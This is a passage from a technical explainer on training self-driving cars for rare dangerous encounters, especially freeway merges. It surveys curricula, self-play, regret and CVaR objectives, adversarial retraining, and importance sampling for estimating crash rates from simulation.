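$V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the return. The idea is reasonable, because a policy that does well against an adversary should also do well in traffic that is nearly the same, but the penalty can be too large for the guarantee to be useful. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common choice and the one the paper uses to score the planners' paths, the fraction is about 140. The penalty is then larger than $V_{\max}$ unless the divergence is below $1/140^2$, or about 0.00005. Above that, the theorem only guarantees that the real return is higher than some negative number. Even if returns can go as low as $-V_{\max}$, the guarantee no longer rules out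 any possible return once the divergence passes about 0.0002.

With a divergence of 0.00005, the adversary can shift at most 0.5 per cent of the probability from some paths to others. Any useful adversary shifts far more. If the three paths in the temperature example were equally likely in ordinary traffic, the weighted choice at a temperature of 0.1 would have a divergence of about 0.82, and the penalty would be 127 times $V_{\max}$. Even at a temperature of 1, where the adversary picks the worst path only 41 per cent of the time, the divergence would be 0.015 and the penalty 17 times $V_{\max}$. A companion theorem about the expected cost of safety violations has the same weakness.

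The proof also assumes that real traffic behaves as the traffic prior predicts, so the formula has no term for a difference between the two. Deriving one by the same steps as the proof gives a further penalty of up to 198 times $V_{\max}$, multiplied by the share of probability that the prior assigns wrongly. An error of one per cent could add almost twice $V_{\max}$. If the prior matched real traffic, a developer could skip the theorem and measure the policy directly in traffic drawn from the prior, though rare crashes would take many runs to appear.

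The paper accepts that its guarantee covers only events that the traffic model considers plausible, and such models are least reliable about dangerous encounters.

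## How else can a car be trained on hard cases?

A developer can train a car on hard cases without building an opponent by searching recordings for dangerous encounters, letting conflicts arise among many copies of the driving policy, or changing which results count most in training.

### Picking hard scenes from recordings

A self-driving car can learn little from most recorded driving. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) looked at a random sample of recordings from Waymo's fleet. In about half, the self-driving car was the only road user moving. In another quarter, others were moving but not necessarily close enough to matter.

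To find the useful scenes, the researchers trained a difficulty model, a network that estimates from a ten-second recording how likely self-driving software is to cause a collision or near miss there. Waymo already tests new software in simulated versions of its recordings. The researchers trained the model on 5,600 of these test runs in which the software had caused a collision or near miss and 80,000 in which it had not. The runs came from several versions of the software in different areas, so a high score should mean that a scene is hard in general.

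They then scored more than 5 million recordings and trained an imitation-learning policy on different selections, each a tenth of the total. The table shows results on ordinary, unselected driving. A failure means the car collided, left the road or left the route.

| Training data | Collisions | All failures |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 3.33% |
| Random tenth | 1.50% | 3.28% |
| Easiest tenth | 4.15% | 5.91% |
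| Hardest tenth | 1.23% | 3.10% |
| Gradual shift towards hard scenes | 1.25% | 2.92% |

Ten times as much random driving made no measurable difference. Training on the hardest tenth reduced collisions, but in easy scenes the policy left the road or its route more often. The gradual method avoided most of that increase. It began by sampling all levels of difficulty equally and ended by taking about 35 per cent of its samples from the hardest tenth.

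The difficulty model can miss errors at closed lanes, because a recording would count as easy if the software drove between the cones without nearly hitting anything. Bronstein and colleagues suggest adding traffic violations to the labels.

Imitation also has a weakness in hard scenes, because the policy never learns that a collision is worse than any other departure from the recording. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, another Waymo study, therefore added a reward:

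$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

The second term is behaviour cloning, where $a$ is the human driver's action in situation $s$ and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. Since imitation teaches ordinary driving, the reward can be simple. The ego vehicle loses points only when it comes within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge. The reward has more influence in unfamiliar situations, where there is little human driving to copy.

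The table compares policies trained on the hardest tenth of Waymo's San Francisco recordings. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance travelled along the route relative to the human driver's. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy in simulation until a second network cannot distinguish its driving from a person's.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
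|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method failed 38 per cent less often than the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, it did no better, and the car made less progress.

Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the closed-loop imitation policy. Seven of the combined policy's failures were collisions after a bad merge or a move into the wrong lane, while none of the imitation policy's were. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, and six of the imitation policy's, a replayed vehicle hit the ego vehicle after the ego vehicle had departed from the recording. Replayed vehicles cannot brake to avoid a collision, so the combined policy may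 look worse than it is.

### Letting copies of the policy drive together

Self-play swaps the replayed drivers for copies of one policy, which controls every road user. Each copy tries to reach its own destination, and conflicts arise whenever two copies need the same piece of road, without anyone scripting a dangerous scene.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this on a very large scale with a simulator called Gigaflow. To keep the copies from driving alike, the researchers randomised each one's destination, vehicle type and size, and the weights in its reward. For instance, a copy that loses few points for a collision drives aggressively. Each copy receives its own settings but not the others', so it has to allow for many kinds of driver.

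These varied habits produce much of the danger. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained similar policies and gave each driver a collision penalty with a random weight between 0 and 1. Drivers with a weight below 0.1 would be expected in about 19 per cent of pairs, but they were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. These drivers endanger the ego vehicle much as an adversary would, although nobody directs them to target it.

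Gigaflow's policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, the total was under $8,000. Most of this driving was still uneventful, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues filtered it. They compared the result of each action with a second network's prediction and discarded the samples with the smallest differences, up to 80 per cent of them. This removes many of the ordinary samples that, according to Liu and Feng, only add noise.

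In one of their tests, an obstruction blocks all but one lane of a highway, and every vehicle has to merge into the remaining lane. After a billion simulated steps, only vehicles that started on the right got through. After 10 billion, vehicles from the far left sometimes managed it. After 100 billion, or about 90 million kilometres of driving, every vehicle got through in all 100 runs.

The test was easier than the closures that Waymo's cars drove into. The policy received the obstruction's position directly, so it did not have to recognise cones in a camera image. The other drivers were also copies of the same policy, so they had all learned to merge together.

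Sisask and colleagues found signs that such policies depend on this cooperation. They staged 63 encounters in which a vehicle on a side road should have given way to one on the main road. No vehicles collided, but the vehicle on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of cases. Hiding the line that marks who should yield changed the outcome only once. A human driver on a freeway may expect the merging car to wait, and a policy that relies on being let in could pull out in front of someone who does not slow down.

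Gigaflow's policy nevertheless did well among other kinds of driver. It was tested in Waymax, a simulator based on recorded Waymo scenes, where the other vehicles followed their recorded paths but adjusted their speed by a formula. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.42 per cent, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that only five of those collisions were avoidable and the policy's fault. They also report an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents in self-play, but for that test they set every driver to put safety first.

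Sisask and colleagues could not match these results with smaller networks and far less training. Their better policy collided in 2.20 per cent of Waymax scenes after 57 years of simulated driving. It also sometimes avoided the penalty for running red lights by driving in the oncoming lane, because the penalty applied only to crossing the stop line in the vehicle's own lane.

Training on more varied roads helps. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports that a self-play policy's rate of at-fault collisions with vehicles that follow a standard driving formula fell from 42.8 per cent after training on 10 maps to 28.9 per cent on 100 and 5.8 per cent on 1,000. Adding 30 minutes of human driving to the 100 maps lowered the rate to 16.8 per cent, a smaller improvement than adding 900 maps. Human data may still be needed to make policies drive more like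 people, since *SPACeR* (2025) identifies departure from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads.

### Choosing scenes by regret

The developer still has to decide where each self-play scene starts. Random choice wastes time on scenes that the policy has already mastered and on others where no policy could do better. Regret separates these from scenes worth practising. It is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own:

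$$\text{Regret}_m(\theta)=\max_{\theta'}J_m(\theta')-J_m(\theta)$$

Here $J_m$ is the average return in scene $m$. If a truck cuts across the ramp and hits the ego vehicle whatever the ego vehicle does, the current policy and the best possible one both get a return of −100, so the regret is zero and training skips the scene. If the policy gets −40 in a merge where a better one would get 6, the regret is 46. STRIVE's search for an escape also separates avoidable collisions from unavoidable ones, but unlike regret, it doesn't count lost progress, such as a needless stop at the end of the ramp.

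Nobody knows the best achievable return in a complicated scene, so developers have to estimate it. One method uses the highest return the policy has had there so far. But if the policy has crashed every time, its best result is also a crash, and the estimated regret is close to zero even if a good driver would have got through. The method can therefore discard a hard scene along with the impossible ones. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), which is not about driving, reports that current regret estimates fail to identify challenging scenes.

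A simpler score, learnability, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of vehicles that reach their destination. It is highest when half of them succeed. It has the same weakness, because it is zero if every vehicle fails.

Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, tested several such scores in self-play on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Unlike Waymo's difficulty model, their system updates a scene's score as the policy learns. It replays high-scoring scenes more often and occasionally returns to scenes it hasn't replayed recently, whose scores may be out of date.

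With 1,000 training scenes, the system reached a 99 per cent success rate a billion steps earlier than random selection did, and in 77 per cent less time. With 80,000 scenes and learnability as the score, it needed 72 per cent fewer steps. Preferring scenes with many vehicles worked equally well at that larger scale, but no single score was best at every scale.

These are gains in training speed, since random selection also eventually reached 99 per cent. A vehicle succeeded if it reached its destination, even after a collision, so the success rate is a poor measure of safety.

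Learnability may also be a poor guide to merges. If one car fails to merge and the only other vehicle succeeds, $p$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.25. If the car is the only one of 20 vehicles to fail, $p$ is 0.95 and the score is less than 0.05, although the merge is probably harder. In the experiments, learnability came to favour scenes with few vehicles, while the regret estimates favoured dense traffic.

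### Training on the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, leaves the choice of scenes alone and changes how training weighs the results. To calculate it, sort the returns from $n$ runs from worst to best, $G_{(1)}\le\dots\le G_{(n)}$, and average the worst fraction $\alpha$:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)},\qquad k=\lceil\alpha n\rceil$$

The brackets around $\alpha n$ mean rounding up. *RiSE-Drive* (2026) uses this formula to help rank the paths that a car might take. Suppose that two policies each complete ten merges:

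- The bold policy's returns are −40, 8 and eight 10s.
- The cautious policy's returns are −2, 2, four 5s and four 6s.

The bold policy has the higher average, 4.8 against 4.4. With $\alpha=0.2$, CVaR averages the two worst merges, which gives −16 for the bold policy and 0 for the cautious one. Training for CVaR would therefore favor the cautious policy.

Value at risk, an older measure, uses only the return at the boundary of the worst fifth. Here that is the second-worst return, which is 8 for the bold policy and 2 for the cautious one, so the bold policy scores higher despite the crash. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) prefers CVaR because value at risk doesn't measure how severe the worst losses are.

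The drawback is that, with $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, only ten of every thousand simulated merges affect the policy. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, address this shortage of data by fitting a curve to the worst results and using it to estimate even worse ones. In their tests on financial hedging, policies trained this way lost less in extreme conditions and behaved much like ordinary CVaR policies the rest of the time.

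Some driving systems estimate the tail differently. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) trains several networks to predict the distribution of possible returns from an action, then optimises the policy for the lower end of that distribution. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) samples possible movements of surrounding traffic during training and penalises the planner for those that violate its safety margin most.

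### The same merges under each method

An invented example shows how the methods differ. Suppose 10,000 merges consist of four kinds of scene, and a half-trained policy gets the following returns.

| Scene | Number of merges | Policy's return | Best possible return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 9,000 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Dense traffic | 900 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Van speeds up alongside | 99 | −40 | 6 | 46 |
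| Truck sweeps across the ramp | 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The next table shows what each method would train on most, first with this policy and then after it has learned to handle the van as well as possible.

| Method | At first | After solving the van scene |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Light traffic | Light traffic |
| Min-max training | Truck | Truck |
| CVaR, worst 1% | Van | Dense traffic |
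| Regret | Van | Dense traffic |
| Fixed difficulty score | Van | Van |
| Self-play with filtering | Probably dense traffic | Probably dense traffic |

Min-max training keeps returning to the truck. If a traffic prior rules the truck out, min-max training starts with the van and then moves to dense traffic, as regret-based training does. ADV-0 weights its choice of scenes, so it would spread training over several of them.

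CVaR depends heavily on $\alpha$. The worst 1 per cent contains all 99 van merges and the truck. The worst 10 per cent is nine-tenths dense traffic, while the worst 0.01 per cent is the truck alone.

The fixed difficulty score skips the truck scene because Waymo's model counts only collisions that Waymo's own software caused. The score also keeps selecting the van scene after the policy has solved it. The self-play entry assumes the same mix of scenes, but the real mix would depend on the drivers' randomised habits.

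No one appears to have published an experiment that compares min-max training, CVaR, regret and self-play on the same scenes with the same amount of computing. Lu and colleagues compared training by imitation, by reward and by a mixture of the two. Koprulu and colleagues compared ways of choosing scenes, but included neither an adversary nor CVaR. The ADV-0 experiments compared adversaries with one another and with log replay.

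Crash rates from separate papers are not directly comparable. Gigaflow's policy collided in 0.42 per cent of its Waymo scenes and ADV-0's policies in about 16 per cent of theirs, but Gigaflow's policy trained for a trillion steps and ADV-0's for about a million. Gigaflow's policy also received other vehicles' positions directly, while ADV-0's relied on 30 simulated laser beams.

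## What have studies of merging and freeway accidents found?

Researchers tested most of these training methods in mixed traffic, much of it on city streets. Other studies focus only on merging or on freeway conflicts.

### How researchers model a merge

The simplest model is gap acceptance, in which a driver pulls in once the gap is long enough. Suppose a van behind the gap is faster than the ego vehicle by $\Delta v$, and its driver reacts after $t_r$ seconds and then brakes at $b$. If the ego vehicle holds its speed, the van gets closer by

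$$g=\Delta v\,t_r+\frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2b}$$

before the two speeds match, so the ego vehicle needs at least that much room behind it. With a one-second reaction and gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, entering at 25 metres per second in front of a van doing 29 takes 8 metres. Entering at 15 takes 63.

A car that follows such a rule can wait too long. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020) tested a rule-based gap model and a learned policy, trained only in ordinary traffic, against adversaries. In most runs, the adversaries trapped the gap model behind other vehicles, while the learned policy crashed. The gap model crashed much less often, but on a ramp, a trapped car reaches the end of its lane without merging.

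Gap acceptance also leaves out the van driver's decision. *Formulation of Deep Reinforcement Learning Architecture Toward Autonomous Driving for On-Ramp Merge* (2017) points out that this driver may slow down or change lanes to help, or speed up to keep the car out. Game theory treats the merge as two choices that depend on each other. In this invented example, the first number in each cell is the ego vehicle's payoff and the second is the van driver's.

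| | Van yields | Van holds its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle goes first | 10, 8 | −100, −100 |
| Ego vehicle goes behind | 2, 5 | 6, 10 |

The game has two stable outcomes, one with the ego vehicle in front and one with the van in front, and each driver prefers a different one. If the ego vehicle believes that the van will yield with probability $y$, going first is the better choice when

$$10y-100(1-y)>2y+6(1-y)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y>0.93$$

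So the ego vehicle has to watch the van until it estimates a high probability that the van will yield. Suppose its estimate starts at 50 per cent, and 80 per cent of drivers who intend to yield ease off within a second, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. If the van eases off in that time, the estimate rises to 89 per cent, which is still too low. Another independent sign of the same strength would raise it above 98 per cent. But at 25 metres per second, the ego vehicle uses up 25 metres of the lane for every extra second it watches.

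People sometimes misjudge merges as well. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023), pairs of volunteers drove towards the same merge point under 11 conditions, 90 times each. They collided in 28 of the 990 trials, or 2.8 per cent. The rate on real ramps is surely far lower, because the experiment set up a conflict on purpose and nobody could get hurt.

### What the recordings contain

Many merging studies use a recording called NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation). Cameras on a building in Emeryville, California, filmed about 500 metres of Interstate 80, with six lanes and an on-ramp, for 45 minutes on an April afternoon in 2005. *Freeway Merging in Congested Traffic* (2017) smoothed the vehicles' paths to reduce tracking errors, then extracted 637 merges. *On-Demand Trajectory Predictions for Interaction Aware Highway Driving* (2019) looked for pairs of through vehicles around a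 merging car and found 420 in this recording and 292 in a similar one of US 101. Both recordings show rush-hour traffic, so a model trained on them learns mainly how people merge in congestion.

The German exiD dataset, recorded in 2021, is larger and covers faster traffic. It tracks 69,172 vehicles at seven motorway entries and exits over more than 16 hours. Four of the sites have no speed limit, according to Tactics2D's *exiD (LevelX)*. *A reproducible approach to merging behavior analysis based on High Definition Map* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) examined four sites with acceleration lanes of about 160 to 220 metres. Two of these sites had 3,047 merges between them. When no vehicle was within 100 metres behind, drivers took about 3.4 seconds on average to move over and used a little over a third of the acceleration lane. When there was one, they took more than four seconds and used about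 half.

Most of these merges were easy. Li and colleagues found that in fewer than 6 per cent of cases, another vehicle drew alongside the merging car and ended up in front of it. They describe these cases as often high-risk, and the merging driver needed more time and used more of the lane. Six per cent of the merges at the two sites would be about 180, and few of those would be close to a collision.

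Actual crashes are rarer still. *Z-Merge* (2025) cites an estimate that 1.7 per cent of traffic deaths occur during merges or lane changes. At the US death rate for 2025, that is one such death in about 5 billion miles of driving. By comparison, *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 45,000 kilometres (28,000 miles) of driving on German motorways.

Researchers therefore look for near misses. *Ozone* (2026) describes a collection of traffic recordings in which near misses are labelled automatically, using measures such as time to collision. At its freeway site, conflicts with a time to collision below two seconds were spread along both carriageways. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) recommends another dataset, CitySim, for safety research because it contains many critical events, including some at freeway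 merges.

The recordings also show how drivers already on the freeway respond to merging vehicles. *Modeling the Lane-Change Reactions to Merging Vehicles for Highway On-Ramp Simulations* (2024) examined drivers who stayed within 60 metres of a merging vehicle for more than five seconds and would have ended up behind it. In exiD, 92.2 per cent stayed in their lane, as did 97.7 per cent in a second dataset. A merging car can't rely on other drivers to move over, though some of those who stayed in their lane may have slowed down.

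### CRASH: retraining against old opponents

*CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) studied a conflict between an adversary and an ego vehicle on a straight two-lane highway with no ramp. The adversary started in one of eight positions around the ego vehicle. It learned by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network estimates the return from each available action. It received a large reward for a collision and a small one for reducing the time to collision, because it rarely found a crash from most starting positions when only collisions were rewarded.

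After training, the adversary caused a crash in 97 per cent of encounters with a rule-based driver and 90 per cent with a learned one. These rates are weak evidence about either driver because the adversary had no traffic prior or similar constraint on its behaviour. When it started behind the ego vehicle, it soon learned to speed up and ram it. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that not all such collisions are informative, and they plan to look for ones where the ego vehicle is clearly at fault.

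In the second, more useful half of the experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues retrained the learned driver against the adversary, then the adversary against the new driver, for five cycles. They compared three ways of choosing opponents: always using the latest one, picking at random from the current and earlier ones, or favouring strong ones, as ranked by the Elo system used in chess. For each method, the table gives the driver's average crash rate against all five adversaries that method produced.

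| Cycles completed | Latest opponent | Random opponent | Strong opponents favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 64% | 56% |
| 1 | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| 2 | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| 3 | 59% | 45% | 52% |
| 4 | 66% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 | 52% | 38% | 58% |

All three methods did about equally well after two cycles, but only random choice kept most of the gain. The driver that always trained against the latest adversary lost its ability to deal with earlier ones. It ended with a crash rate of 20 per cent against the latest adversary and about 60 per cent against each of the four before it.

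In their summary, Kulkarni and colleagues give the improvement from random choice as 26 per cent, but the crash rate fell from 64 to 38 per cent, which is 26 percentage points, or about 41 per cent of the original rate. Each method faced its own adversaries, so small differences between the columns mean little. The paper doesn't report how the retrained drivers behave in ordinary traffic. A driver that still crashes in 38 per cent of encounters isn't safe, though some of those crashes may have been impossible to avoid.

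### Learning to merge by speed alone

*A Systematic Study of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schester, 2024) describes how Schester and Luis Ortiz extended their earlier study of two-vehicle merges to busier scenes. The road is a taper merge, where the ramp runs straight into the through lane. The ego vehicle can't steer. To reach the merge point before or after the through traffic, it accelerates at up to 4 metres per second squared or brakes at up to 5.

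Vehicles already on the freeway keep a constant speed, change speed at random, or react according to a policy that is also learning to avoid collisions. The self-driving car earns 1,000 points for merging and loses at least 100,000 for a collision. It also loses a small amount each time it uses the throttle or brake.

The first version has one merging vehicle and two through vehicles. The second adds a car ahead on the ramp and more through traffic. Schester tested each from a range of starting positions, and compared the first with idealised control, in which the vehicles take the best possible actions. The table shows the collision rate from the worst starting position for each ramp length.

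| Ramp length | Three vehicles | Fuller traffic | Idealised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 60 to 90 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 m | 2% | 60% | 0% |
| 40 m | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 m | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simple physics explains much of this pattern. Suppose two five-metre cars are side by side at 29 metres per second. If the merging car accelerates as hard as it can and the other holds its speed, the merging car needs about 1.6 seconds and 51 metres to get one car length ahead. If the other car also brakes as hard as it can, the merging car needs only about 33 metres, but on a ramp shorter than that, neither training nor cooperation can prevent contact.

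The 50 per cent at 100 metres came from a single starting position, which shows that a nearly perfect controller can fail in a scene that looks easy. The tests in heavier traffic also left out the vehicles that react. The tables include only collisions, so a car that merged one metre ahead of a truck without hitting it would pass.

The learning was unstable too. Schester saved a version of the controller every 25,000 episodes and picked the one with the fewest collisions in a standard test. With three vehicles, the best version came after 350,000 of 2.5 million episodes. In heavier traffic, the controller eventually came to brake as hard as possible in every situation. If the published rates come from the same test used to pick the best version, they make the controller look somewhat better than it is.

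Schester notes that earlier work had proved collision-free control impossible for two vehicles that cannot coordinate. For example, if two identical cars are level with each other and follow the same fixed rule, both speed up or both slow down, and they stay level. Training can make this less common, but something has to break the tie, such as a signal, a rule about who goes first or a difference in how the cars drive.

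### Working out whether the other driver will yield

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) deals with that uncertainty directly. Its planner simulates many possible actions and favours those with the best predicted results. The predictions are ego-conditioned, meaning they depend on what the ego vehicle does. In the on-ramp test, the ego vehicle has to infer whether a vehicle approaching in the through lane will yield.

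In the paper's example, the approaching vehicle doesn't yield. The planner detects this and waits until the lane is safe. Rival planners that also used ego-conditioned predictions overestimated cooperation and collided. One possible reason is that people mostly pull in after someone has made room, so a model trained on their driving may learn that pulling in causes others to make room.

The new planner had no collisions in 20 runs. By the same 95 per cent test used for miles without a death, its true collision rate could still be as high as 14 per cent. In a separate test of merging from an adjacent lane, it completed 75 per cent of its merges, against 37.5 to 62.5 per cent for four rivals. The paper reports 20 runs for this test too, but 37.5 per cent of 20 is 7.5, which can't be a count of merges. All the rates would fit 16 runs, in which case the planner completed two more merges than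 its closest rival. The cars in that test averaged about 3.4 metres per second, or 12 km/h, a speed more typical of a traffic jam than of normal freeway driving.

### When the car's measurements are wrong

CRASH and Schester's controller both receive other vehicles' positions and speeds without error, which is still common. For example, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) cover merging, exiting and adversarial events in the CARLA simulator, but read every vehicle's state directly from CARLA.

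Small errors matter in a merge. If the ego vehicle underestimates a van's speed by one metre per second, the van will be four metres further forward than expected after a four-second merge. That is most of the five-metre gap in Schester's tightest tests.

In *Robust Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles at Highway On-Ramps*, He and colleagues (2022) trained a merging policy to cope with such errors. One adversary disturbs the environment, for instance by changing how well the tyres grip the road. A second attack alters the policy's observations in whatever way changes its behaviour most. In simplified form, training then solves

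$$\max_\theta J(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D\big(\pi_\theta(s),\,\pi_\theta(\tilde s)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the policy's behaviour given the true situation $s$, $\tilde s$ is the altered version, and $D$ measures the difference between the two responses. The method puts a similar limit on changes in the estimated return. He and colleagues report that it beat competing methods in simulated traffic of three different densities.

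If the limit $\varepsilon$ is loose, a small error can make the car pull in when it should wait, but if it is tight, the car may respond too weakly to a real change, such as a van that has just begun to speed up.

Other studies make merging easier by assuming that the car has outside help. In *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021) train automated cars on the ramp and in the through lane to cooperate. *Z-Merge* relies on traffic information from roadside equipment. A robotaxi surrounded by human drivers usually has neither cooperating automated cars nor roadside information.

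The crash rates from these simulations therefore cannot predict crash rates on real ramps. Findings about training are more likely to carry over. The forgetting in CRASH comes from changing opponents, and opponents change in detailed simulators too. In ADV-0's experiments, an outdated adversary also made training worse. Schester's result for very short ramps depends on acceleration and distance, so better software cannot change it.

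### An obstruction just past the ramp

None of these merging studies describes a crash, a stopped car or a coned-off lane just after the ramp, although Waymo's cars had trouble with stopping and closed lanes in 2025 and 2026. Other researchers may have studied such scenes. The closest self-play experiment is Gigaflow's blocked highway, where every vehicle had to merge into one lane, but those vehicles were already on the highway.

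Speeding up to match the traffic makes an ordinary merge safer, but an obstruction changes what the ego vehicle should do. In the earlier example, the ego vehicle accelerates along a 200-metre lane. If a car is stopped 30 metres past the end of that lane, the ego vehicle has to notice it from at least 92 metres away, assuming a one-second reaction and braking at 6 metres per second squared. If it notices the car any later, it will be going too fast to stop in time because of the speed it has gained for the merge.

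Schester's controller could not do this, because it treats every gap longer than 30 metres as 30 metres. It also treats any closing speed above 10 metres per second as 10, so it cannot distinguish a stopped car from a slow one. These limits do little harm when traffic moves at a similar speed, but they would have to change before anyone could train the controller on a scene like the one on US 101.

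A closed lane is even harder to represent. In the two-lane version of the system that Yan and colleagues describe, the policy receives the car's own state, the states of up to four surrounding vehicles and a few details about lanes and target speed, but nothing about cones or signs. When a lane has no vehicle ahead, the software inserts an imaginary one at the edge of the car's range, travelling at the maximum speed. An empty lane closed off by cones would therefore appear in the policy's input as the fastest lane on the road.

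## How is a crash rate estimated from events that almost never happen?

After training, the adversary in CRASH caused a crash in 90 per cent of its encounters with a learned driver. A tester can't infer the driver's crash rate on a real freeway from that figure, because real drivers almost never behave like the adversary. To estimate that rate, the tester has to correct for how much more often each danger occurs in the simulator than in real traffic.

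### Why a failure count is not a crash rate

Studies of dangerous scenes usually report the share of simulation runs that end in a collision. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), for example, defines its "general collision rate" that way. A crash rate is the number of crashes per mile, or per merge, when dangers occur as often as in real traffic. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a University of Michigan traffic simulator, points out that predefined scenarios cannot provide such a rate because the scenarios don't occur in realistic proportions.

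In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) simulated a car on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. The car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs in ordinary traffic and once in 310 runs when other vehicles attacked it, so its crash rate was about 20,000 times higher under attack.

Importance sampling converts the second kind of number into the first. Let $x$ stand for everything the surrounding traffic does in a run, $p(x)$ for its probability in real traffic, and $q(x)$ for its probability in the simulator. Let $f(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate $\mu$ is the sum of $f(x)p(x)$ over all possible runs. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves it unchanged:

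$$\mu=\sum_x f(x)\,p(x)=\sum_x f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

The right-hand side is the average of $f(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$ over runs drawn from the simulator. A tester can therefore estimate the rate from $n$ simulated runs:

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,f(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Each crash is weighted by the ratio $w$, so if the simulator stages an event a thousand times more often than it really happens, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it equals the true rate on average over many repeated tests. This requires $q(x)$ to be above zero for every run that could happen in reality and end in a crash (Owen, 2018, *Monte Carlo* lecture).

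Adaptive stress testing also accounts for how likely each behaviour is, but it searches for the most likely failure, while a crash rate has to include every failure.

### A worked example

Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously in 1 of every 10,000 merges, and the self-driving car crashes in 1 of every 100 such cut-ins. If it never crashes otherwise, its crash rate is 1 per million merges.

In plain simulation, where cut-ins occur at their natural frequency, estimating the crash rate with a typical error of 10 per cent takes about 100 crashes, just as training takes about 100 critical samples for the same accuracy. If the crash rate $\mu$ is one in a million merges, observing that many crashes takes about $100/\mu$, or 100 million, merges. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash at any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million. Estimating that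 probability with the same error would take between 100 million and 100 billion time steps.

Now suppose that the simulator stages the cut-in in half of all merges. Its weight is $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The table shows the expected results.

| | Plain simulation | Cut-in staged half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges | 100,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Dangerous cut-ins | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
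| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0002 |
| Estimated rate | 100 ÷ 100,000,000 = one in a million | 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = one in a million |

Both tests contain the same number of cut-ins and crashes, so they are about equally precise. The second needs 1/5,000 as much simulation because it leaves out nearly 100 million merges in which nothing happened.

A safer car takes longer to test. If the ego vehicle crashed in only 1 of every 1,000 cut-ins, the second test would need 200,000 merges. The tester could reduce that number by also choosing which cut-ins to stage, for instance by including more that leave a short gap. The ideal simulator would stage only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every run would then have a weight of exactly $\mu$, the crash rate, so a single run would be enough to find it. But designing such a simulator requires already knowing $\mu$.

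### Choosing when a vehicle attacks

In realistic traffic, each vehicle can do many things at every step, and the weight of a run is a product over all the steps:

$$w=\prod_{k}\frac{p(u_k\mid s_k)}{q(u_k\mid s_k)}$$

Here $u_k$ is what the surrounding vehicles do at step $k$, and $s_k$ is the situation they are in. Suppose a van has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cutting in at a certain moment, and the simulator raises that chance to 1 in 10. The run's weight is then multiplied by 0.001 if the van cuts in, and by 0.9999/0.9, or about 1.11, if it doesn't.

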